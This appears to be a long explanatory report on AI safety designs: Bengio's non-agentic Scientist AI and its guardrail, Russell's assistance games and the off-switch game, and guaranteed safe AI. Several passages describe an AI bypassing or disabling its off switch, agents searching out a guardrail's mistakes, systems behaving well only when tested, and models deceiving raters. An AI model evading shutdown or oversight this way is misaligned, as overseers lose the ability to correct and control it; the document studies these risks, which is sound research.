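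The 2026 design forbids this kind of reward. Training may penalize the Predictor for disagreeing with the posterior, including about future events, but may never reward or penalize it for what its predictions cause in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It also applies to developers, who may not keep one saved version of the network over another because it did better after release. They may record what happened after release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

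Companies could find that rule hard to follow. A firm that sells a predictor will want to keep the versions its customers like and drop the others, which would select predictors by their consequences even if the training code does not.

The formal definition uses relabeling. Take two possible futures that the past gives no reason to tell apart, such as heads and tails on a coin that nobody has tossed yet, and swap their labels. Let σ stand for any swap of this sort that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, and σ*Q* for the Predictor with its questions relabeled accordingly. The penalty is consequence-invariant if

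*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)

for every such σ. A training rule that preferred heads would break the equation, because swapping the labels would change the score. The steps by which training updates the network must have the same symmetry.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's published forecast affects the odds, so forecasting a 70% chance of moving right makes the chance 70%. Many different forecasts are therefore accurate, and an accurate predictor could still drive the counter to +5, for example, by forecasting "right" below that point and "left" above it. Consequence invariance rules this out by requiring any pull at one position to have an equal and opposite pull at its mirror image on the other side of zero. The protection is incomplete even in this simple example, because the Predictor could still drive the counter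 to zero, which is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to test for this property from a system's behavior. They think developers can build it into the training code, but have not yet worked out exactly how their practical rule against rewarding consequences relates to the formal definition.

### The guardrail

A Predictor that only outputs probabilities takes no action by itself. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, sends it questions, runs tools and selects what to release. People can read this code and audit its rules, whereas a goal hidden among billions of network weights is very hard to find.

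The scaffold includes the guardrail. Before it releases an answer *q*, it asks the same Predictor how likely a harmful event *H* is if the answer goes out, and how likely *H* is if it does not. Designers describe *H* in ordinary language. The scaffold then compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement:

Δ = log-odds of *H* if released − log-odds of *H* if withheld

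If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. If the description of *H* is ambiguous, the Predictor should give weight to each reading, and a dangerous reading raises Δ.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. Suppose the Predictor estimates the chance of a serious outage at 1 in 10,000 without the patch and 3 in 10,000 with it. The odds triple, so Δ is about 1.1, and a guardrail with α set at 0.5 blocks the patch.

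The threshold is relative, so it permits a larger absolute increase in risk when the starting risk is higher. With an α of 0.5, the permitted increase is less than 1 in 10,000 if the starting risk is 1 in 10,000, but more than five percentage points if the starting risk is 10%. Using the rule also means assuming that doing nothing is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where inaction carries risk, as it often does in an emergency, need a separate analysis.

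A further difficulty comes from scale, and it is easier to see with a limit on plain probability. Suppose the guardrail approves any action with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm. That may be tolerable for one action. A million approved actions could cause up to

1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 10,000) = 100

expected harms. Most actions would probably fall well below the limit, so 100 is a ceiling. But an operator who wants to guarantee no more than one expected harm has to lower the limit to 1 in a million. To keep the chance of any harm at all below 1%, the limit must be 1 in 100 million, and it must shrink further as use grows.

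Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers can add up to an unacceptable risk. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers or keeping a running total, but they leave the details to future work. With a stricter limit, the Predictor would also have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 million from one of 1 in 10,000. Data on rare disasters are scarce, so a cautious system might refuse many requests.

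### The safety bound

All of this depends on training actually producing an honest Predictor. The central theorem of the 2026 paper limits the chance that it produces a dangerous one:

νₜ{*Q* is dangerous} ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell

The symbols have these meanings:

- *Q* is a Predictor, and νₜ is the probability distribution over the Predictors that training might have produced after *t* steps.
- *Q* is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event *H* by more than a set amount, *A*_safe, compared with never answering any question. The threshold α applies to one answer, while *A*_safe applies to the whole period of use.
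- *R*_shell is a measure of how rare dangerous Predictors are before training. Group all randomly initialized networks by their score on the penalty *J*, find the share of dangerous ones in each group, and take the largest share.
- *C*_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors within any group.

In an invented example, at most one network in a trillion is dangerous at any given score, and training can multiply that share by at most a thousand. The chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is then at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so whether the bound is reassuring depends almost entirely on whether that share and the multiplier are small.

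The case for a small *R*_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) compares causing such harm by chance to winning at Go by luck. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes about a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the hypothetical example of a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users despite a guardrail. The guardrail would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical messages for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of a Predictor making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

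The independence is doubtful because errors in neural networks tend to share causes. A Predictor that underrated the danger of emotional dependence would misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and one such flaw is far more likely than 10,000 independent errors. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only an illustration and the theorem does not assume independence. Correlated errors therefore do not invalidate the theorem, but the size of *R*_shell remains unknown.

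The Go comparison also shows why *C*_bad matters so much. Random networks never play like champions, yet developers train networks that do, because the training rewards winning. The safety argument therefore needs training that never rewards anything correlated with danger. Consequence invariance removes the direct reward, but danger could still correlate with a feature that training favors, such as skill at modeling how people scheme. Bengio and colleagues consider a strong correlation of this kind unlikely, though they cannot compute either quantity directly.

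The argument rests on these assumptions:

- The harm in question requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of the training penalty.
- Training does not greatly increase their share, and it carries no signal about consequences.
- Nobody has chosen the prior or the data in order to steer the results.
- A perfectly honest Predictor behind the guardrail would itself be safe enough over the whole period of use.

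The last assumption is stronger than it looks, because the theorem measures danger by the posterior, the best estimate the data allow, rather than by what would really happen. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still help cause a disaster.

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that the argument covers a Predictor that develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents that developers build on top of a Predictor. The paper also excludes hostile inputs and groups of interacting Predictors. The bound therefore only partly addresses loss of control and does not address misuse or concentration of power.

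### Turning the predictor into an agent

A predictor becomes part of an agent as soon as someone uses its predictions to choose actions. Suppose a company wants to win a contract. A short program lists possible moves and queries the Predictor for each one's chance of success, which is 40% for an ordinary bid, 55% for a discounted bid and 90% for a bribe. The program carries out the move with the highest chance, adds the result to the context and queries the Predictor again. Together, the program and the Predictor form an agent that bribes officials, even though the Predictor has no preference among the moves.

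In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could create this loop on purpose or by accident. Bengio was planning to use it himself by 16 April 2026, when Wiblin recorded the interview for 80,000 Hours. He said that the world demands agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an agent with the same kind of safety guarantee. The program would check how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, so the bribe should score badly.

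The weakness of this arrangement is that an agent searching for the best-scoring action is also searching for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. An agent that tries 100,000 harmful variations will find about ten that get through. The accuracy results in the 2026 paper show that, with enough computing power, confident errors become vanishingly rare among the questions the system typically receives, but these results don't cover the unusual questions an agent asks when it hunts for loopholes.

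Bengio responded in April by proposing to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network that answers different kinds of questions. Developers could then keep the agent from optimizing hard where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. The network would output its confidence in each estimate, and the scaffold would reject actions for which that confidence is low. Bengio said the chance of such an agent achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord would be exponentially small.

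Bengio also called the fully adversarial case, in which someone else trains an agent to beat the guardrail, "hopeless". This matters for the near-term plan of putting a Scientist AI guardrail around agents that other companies have trained by reinforcement learning. It could catch many harmful actions, but a smarter agent that learned from the guardrail's refusals might eventually get past it. He describes the guardrail as a way to gain time.

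The published proof does not cover the agentic version, which companies would most like to have. Bengio and colleagues put agents outside the scope of the 2026 paper and warn that training the Predictor through its own interactions with the world would bring back the selection by consequences that they want to exclude. In July, LawZero described agentic extensions as current research. The guarantee also requires training from scratch, and Bengio said in April that fine-tuning an existing model would void it.

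### Objections to predictors without goals

**It would model itself.** A system that understands the world well will also understand that it is part of the world, and critics worry that it might then start to act on its own behalf. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed having it answer as though it did not exist or could not affect anything. That removes the incentive but makes some answers wrong, because people act on forecasts. The 2026 version lets the Predictor model itself. The Predictor treats the release of an answer as an outside intervention and predicts what would follow, while training ignores whether the result is good or bad. A system can predict the effects of its answers without aiming for them, and the reply is convincing to that extent.

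A goal could still arise by accident inside the network. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a goal would have to show up in the Explainer's written reasoning or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which should be rare under the bound. They admit that the network could encode beliefs that never appear in its output. This is part of the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it internally represents instead of what a person would say. In his 2025 talk, Bengio claimed only a partial solution, in which the system may leave out something it represents internally but can be trusted when it is confident. Asked what might prove hardest, he said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of the system's unobserved statements would drift away from ordinary language. If "harm" came to mean something slightly different inside the system, the guardrail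 would check for the wrong thing.

**Its answers would change what it predicts.** If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast that the bank is sound may keep it sound. Both forecasts would be correct. The 2026 paper requires a released probability *q* to remain right once people have heard it:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, release of *q*)

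The equation in the bank example has at least two solutions. The Predictor has no basis for choosing between them, so the scaffold chooses by a rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one with less expected harm. If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold releases the one that comes closest. This is sensible, but whoever writes the rule decides which forecasts come true, which would give them considerable power when the forecasts are about elections or financial markets.

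**The user would supply the goals.** A user could misuse even an honest predictor by asking it for dangerous knowledge or building it into a program that pursues goals. The 2026 paper does not dispute this, but argues that the goals would at least be visible in code that people can audit, and that the guardrail could refuse dangerous requests. Neither helps much if the person in charge removes the guardrail, and Bengio gave this reason when he told 80,000 Hours that technical safety is not sufficient. The design might still prevent an accidental AI takeover, but that would not rule out a catastrophe caused by misuse.

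One objection is that a Scientist AI might be less capable than an agent because it only studies records, while people and the most successful AI agents learn what causes what by trying things. Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. The scaffold can also search databases or run code to improve a particular answer. A good Predictor can estimate which real experiment would teach the most, and people or a guarded agent can carry it out.

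Bengio also expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than today's models, because it would reason about causes and so cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin was skeptical, because companies would presumably be investing in the method if that were true. Bengio answered that companies did not yet understand the method, since he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. His explanation is plausible, but nobody can judge the claim about capability without a working system.

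### Experiments so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and no results from a trained Scientist AI appear to be public. In April, Bengio described two experiments that LawZero wanted to run. In one, researchers would use the new method to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare each with an ordinary open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and rewritten data, and measure whether deception falls during training. The smaller models would come closer to meeting the conditions of the proof, but the larger ones would be more useful.

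Bengio said that in early work, most of the open models his team tried lost points on standard capability tests after a little further training on anything, probably because their makers had tuned them too closely to those tests. A drop in score would therefore not show that the Scientist AI method had made a model less capable, so the team needs a better way to measure the method's effect on capability.

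Experiments could also refute the assumptions behind the safety bound, though not confirm them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but a search that found none would prove little, because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers have few untrained examples at the relevant scores.

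## How would an assistant unsure of human wishes work?

Companies mostly want agents, which Bengio's safety proof does not yet cover. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a design that is an agent from the start but is unsure what people want. He argues that this uncertainty would make it willing to let them switch it off.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

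Researchers have usually built AI by choosing an objective and designing a machine to pursue it as effectively as possible. Russell's main worry about this approach is what Bengio and colleagues call goal misspecification. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. A machine whose only objective was to stop climate change might eliminate the people who cause it.

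Language models don't quite fit this diagnosis, because nobody gives them a fixed objective while they learn to imitate human text. Russell considers them a worse case, because a model that picks up human goals from that text will probably pursue them for itself instead of helping its user. His example is chatbots that try to persuade people to marry them, which is a normal goal for a person but makes no sense for a machine that is supposed to help people.

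Russell's alternative rests on three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) quotes. In paraphrase:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

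"Preferences" here means everything a person cares about in how the future goes. "Behavior" is just as broad and includes reaching for the off switch, from which the machine can infer that it has probably misjudged something.

### Assistance games

The mathematical version of these principles is the assistance game, a model of a human and a machine in which the machine must serve the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard definition. With *H* for the human and *M* for the machine, a game consists of

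⟨*S*, *A*ᴴ, *A*ᴹ, *T*, Θ, *R*, *P*₀, γ⟩

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world, which both players can see.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴹ are the actions open to the human and the machine.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of preferences the human might have. The human's actual preferences are one member of it, θ, which only the human can see.
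- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴹ; θ) is the reward, which depends on θ and is the same for both players.
- *P*₀ gives the starting probabilities of each state and each θ.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The two players try to maximize the same expected total reward, but the machine has to infer θ from what the human does. If θ represents whether someone wants tea or coffee, a machine that sees them reach for the teapot will assign a higher probability to tea. The person may also hold up the teapot to make their preference clear, since both players benefit when the machine learns faster.

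*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. A chatbot trained on ratings can earn a high one by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the machine gains nothing by deceiving them. Asking a question can be worthwhile because the answer improves what the machine does afterward.

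### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem of control to one decision. A machine is considering an action with value *U* to a human. The human knows *U*, but the machine has only a range of estimates. Suppose it treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely. It has three options:

- Acting at once, which bypasses the off switch, yields 10 on average, the midpoint of the range.
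- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Proposing the action and waiting lets the human block it if *U* is negative. The human allows it 60% of the time, and the allowed actions are worth 30 on average, so waiting yields 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting beats acting by 8, which is exactly the harm that the human prevents: a 40% chance of an action that would have cost 20 on average. In general,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

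where E means the average over the machine's estimates. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. The inequality holds because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average can't be lower than either alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

An uncertain machine has reason to leave its off switch alone only if the human's decision carries information about what people want. If the machine believed that people would switch it off at random, as lightning might, waiting for their decision would only risk losing the 10 points, and it would have no reason to leave the switch alone.

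The advantage of asking first disappears if the machine is certain enough. Suppose its range of estimates narrows to between +5 and +15. The average is still 10, but the human would never block the action, so asking also yields 10. Any small drawback to asking, such as a delay, would then make it better to act without asking.

Human error has a similar effect. In the original example, suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the action. Someone who was always wrong would allow only the harmful actions, for an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting therefore yields

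18 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 18 − 26*e*

and this beats 10 only if the human errs less than about 31% of the time. If the machine's estimates instead run from −10 to +90, acting yields 40 and waiting for a perfect human yields 40.5. The human may now err only about 1.2% of the time before the machine does better by bypassing the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

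Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait for the human when it is less sure about the action and when the human's judgment is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of machine beliefs and human errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that if people make mistakes, a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

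An assistant should sometimes deny a person the power to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine far more capable than people might treat adults the same way.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the machine extremely unsure of what people want, but it would then be less useful because it couldn't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss gets steeper as the number of possible actions grows. The machine also shouldn't be so open to correction that it shuts itself down. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, requires that the machine neither block shutdown nor cause it.

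### When the machine knows more than its user

The human in the basic game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

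| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any request concerns modern code, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best possible assistant therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, even though it shares its user's goals exactly and the user is perfectly rational.

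Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that sees everything its user sees never needs to defer. Giving the user more information does not reliably make the assistant defer more. In a variation with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see the full version number raises the average value from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant goes from always asking to asking about only one of the two types of code.

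Bypassing the switch benefits the user on average in these examples. But a user who has less information than the machine can't tell whether a bypass is helpful or the result of the machine misunderstanding its job. A rule that the assistant must always wait would be easier to check, though it would lose some of that benefit.

### Scaling up to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the machine's plans have to account for everything it might learn later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor, but experiments still involved fewer than 20 possible goals.

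Laidlaw and colleagues tested such an assistant in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a small Minecraft-like world while the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each correct move and lose one for each wrong move. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, since most of its early guesses were wrong. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own moves, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from building.

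Their solution, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the plan and the human's next moves, then searches ahead using those predictions, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero does in chess. The researchers compared it with an assistant that imitates an expert human helper, using a simulated player for the counts and real people for the ratings:

| Assistant | Player's actions per house | Share of the house the assistant built | Helpfulness out of 5 |
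|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

When participants removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the other wrong ones too. It treated a correction as evidence about the whole plan, as Russell's third principle requires. The study is an advance in scale, but Minecraft tests helpfulness much more than safety. A misplaced block does little damage, and the researchers did not test whether the assistant would resist being switched off. They also did not include a full version of the rating-based training that companies use for chatbots, which they thought would be hard to adapt to the game.

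Language models raise another problem, because nobody can list in advance everything a user might ask for. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model keep a list of the user's possible goals in plain words, adding, dropping and ranking them as the conversation continues. In tests on grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of the method matched or beat assistants without such a list, at a slightly higher cost. Other language models played the users and did most of the scoring, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would work with real people.

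In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to increase a person's ability to bring about whatever changes that person wants, without guessing the person's goals. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. Such an assistant may avoid some mistakes about what people want, but giving users more power does not protect against misuse.

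The main theoretical advance of 2026 concerns learning over many rounds. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, with Russell among them, give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over *T* rounds, the human and the assistant together earn at least

1 − 1/*e* ≈ 63%

of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as *T*^(3/4). (Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not an error rate.) The shortfall per round shrinks so slowly that halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

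The guarantee covers the worst case, and many real games may be easier. But it requires that the human also follow a prescribed algorithm and that the assistant see the exact reward after every round. Real users don't follow such an algorithm or provide exact rewards.

### Wrong assumptions about people

A machine can be uncertain about some things and badly wrong about others. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a machine that correctly treats the human's preferences as unknown but has a 10% chance of containing a programmer's error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of all cases, one action would make the human lose 50 points, but the faulty machine calculates that it would gain 54. It therefore takes the action in 5% of cases, even if the human orders it to shut down. These cases add an average loss of 2.5, and no other outcome is worth more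 than 2, so the human loses on average whatever they do.

The machine's uncertainty doesn't help here because the error lies outside the possibilities it considers. Carey suggests building in a command that always shuts the machine down, which lets the human earn 0.9 on average. That works only if the machine can't avoid situations where the command applies, and in some versions of the game it can. He concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

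Ma and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they tested their ranking method on 30 multiple-choice questions. The method found the right answer every time when it was among the candidates. When a language model generated the candidates and could leave out the right answer, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than simpler methods.

The machine also needs a theory of how behavior reveals preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this link is much more complicated than any of the standard models of it, so a machine that relies on them could draw false conclusions. It might infer that someone who keeps failing to quit smoking wants to smoke. People may also not know what they want until they have tried it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, show that a machine can still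 help such people under certain conditions. Those who do best alone are not always the easiest to help, because their actions may reveal less about what they have learned.

Supporters can reply that every AI system relies on assumptions about people, and that an assistant unsure of human wishes has at least some chance of discovering its mistakes. It can also have a separate shutdown mechanism. These are good reasons to prefer it to a machine with a fixed objective, but the worst errors lie in assumptions the assistant treats as certain, and only the shutdown mechanism guards against those.

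### Learning enough to stop deferring

As a machine learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer to them. This may not matter much if it has learned correctly, because it will do what they want anyway. A machine that becomes confident too early is dangerous because it will also defer less, while being wrong about what they want.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how easily that can happen. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. After two blocks, the human can signal the right shape by placing a block on the side, but that move would also fit the wrong shape. If the robot starts with probability *b* for the right shape, even a perfectly rational human can raise it no higher than

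2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

A robot that starts out 25% confident in the right shape reaches only 40%, so it continues building the wrong one. If it starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, no move by the human can stop it in time.

Their remedy is a robot that assumes the human chooses moves to teach it. The human could have built the other shape just as well by placing the block on top, so placing it on the side shows the robot which shape is right, and the robot can be corrected whatever it believed at first. The proof covers games in which the human loses nothing by teaching. Other researchers have worried that such robots would misread people who aren't trying to teach, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that people have more control whether or not they are teaching, because the robots are more responsive.

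The off-switch game has another loophole, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, the machine can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision to allow or block the action. A machine with other sources, such as years of the human's email, might disable its switch, study those sources and then decide for itself whether to act.

### Whose preferences?

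Most important decisions affect many people who want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, show that impossibility theorems from voting theory can then apply, and that people may have an incentive to mislead the machine. For example, someone who prefers 20 degrees in a shared office might pretend to want 17 to pull the average down. Fickinger and colleagues study whether having to live with the results for a while can discourage people from acting out a false preference.

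*Vision* (2026) recommends that household assistants distinguish between not knowing what people want and knowing that they disagree. Asking more questions can resolve the uncertainty but not the disagreement, so when people disagree, the assistant might suggest a compromise they can reverse or follow a rule the household has already agreed on. This is sensible for a family, but in a whole society somebody would have to choose the rule. An assistant that served only its owner could also still help that owner gain power over everyone else.

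Preferences also change, and a machine could satisfy people by changing what they want. Russell calls this one of the main philosophical problems. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow preferences to change over time but assume that the machine's actions don't influence those changes. They prove that learning has fundamental limits without a restriction of this kind.

### How far this is from frontier AI

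In 2024 Russell said it would be some time before anyone could replace ChatGPT with one of these assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how a company might adapt its chatbot training. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another model, given the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. This would reward the assistant for asking clarifying questions, and the hidden task would reduce its incentive to fool the user.

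The sketch is plausible, but it replaces the human's real preferences with another model's judgment, which the assistant might learn to exploit. The training would still be reinforcement learning, so it could also produce a network that behaves like an uncertain assistant in simulated conversations but follows some other goal elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn about this problem, which is called goal misgeneralization.

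### What "provably beneficial" covers

Russell calls such machines provably beneficial because, as Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* explains, they would solve a formal problem whose solution is guaranteed to benefit people. The guarantee is about the solution to the problem, not about any particular machine. The basic off-switch theorem, for example, proves that a machine never does worse by waiting if all of these conditions hold:

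- The machine's only goal is the human's benefit, and its probabilities correctly describe what it knows about that benefit.
- The human knows whether the action is good or bad and chooses accordingly.
- Asking costs nothing, and the machine has no other way to learn what the human wants.
- The machine calculates its best option correctly.

Later theorems relax some of these conditions but usually reach weaker conclusions. None shows that a neural network with billions of weights meets the conditions, or that the people who train it have described human preferences correctly. Russell therefore also wants developers to build AI from parts they understand, so that engineers can analyze the whole system as they would an airplane or a nuclear power plant.

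## What would a mathematical guarantee of safety require?

Regulators expect strong evidence about how often an aircraft or a nuclear plant is likely to fail. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, calls for the same standard for powerful AI. It proposes guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that give a system a quantitative safety guarantee. One such guarantee would be a proof that an AI system managing a power grid has at most a 1% chance of causing a blackout in a week.

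AI companies rely mostly on testing, which can miss serious problems. OpenAI and outside experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing is also slow to reveal rare failures. A self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing a million test miles without a crash. Even from a clean record, engineers can learn little about how a car will perform on different roads, or how a system will act after testing if it can recognize a test and behave well only during it.

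### The three components

The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the formal definition, a guaranteed safe AI system consists of

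⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩

- π is the policy, the rule by which the system chooses actions from what it has seen and done so far.
- *m* is the world model. For each state of the world and each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen next.
- ψ is the specification. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy in a world model, such as the probability of avoiding harm.
- *V* is the verifier, which calculates or estimates that number.

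The system qualifies if the verifier's result falls in a permitted range, such as 0.99 or higher. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification, and that the specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.

A mathematical guarantee of safety would not require anyone to understand how the AI system makes its decisions. It may be easier to describe how a power grid responds to commands than to explain what happens inside a neural network that issues them, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a champion's play.

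Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked as intended. The three scales are separate, so a 5 on one is not equivalent to a 5 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
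| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models people have made | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few manageable properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
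| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, using the system's internal states as well |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
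| 8 | – | – | The same, with a measure of how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

### The world model

Engineers already write world models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Writing one by hand may be impossible for something as complicated as an economy, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could draft the model as readable code for experts to audit. Deriving a model from the laws of physics would be safer still but would take an immense amount of computation.

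A world model doesn't have to predict exactly what people will do. Suppose a delivery robot shares a sidewalk with pedestrians. The model can leave each person's direction open and state only that nobody moves more than three meters in a second. The verifier must then show that the robot avoids a collision whichever way people go. This is a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. If δ is the acceptable chance of harm, the policy passes when

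*P*ₚ(harm | π) ≤ δ for every distribution *p* that *m* allows

so even the least favorable distribution has to meet the limit.

A model that is too cautious makes the robot useless. If it allowed for pedestrians moving 30 meters in a second, almost no route on a busy street would count as safe.

### The safety specification

If a reward has no upper limit, an AI system can always gain by pushing further. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has nothing to gain by going to extremes. For example, a specification might require a grid controller to keep the voltage within 5% of its target.

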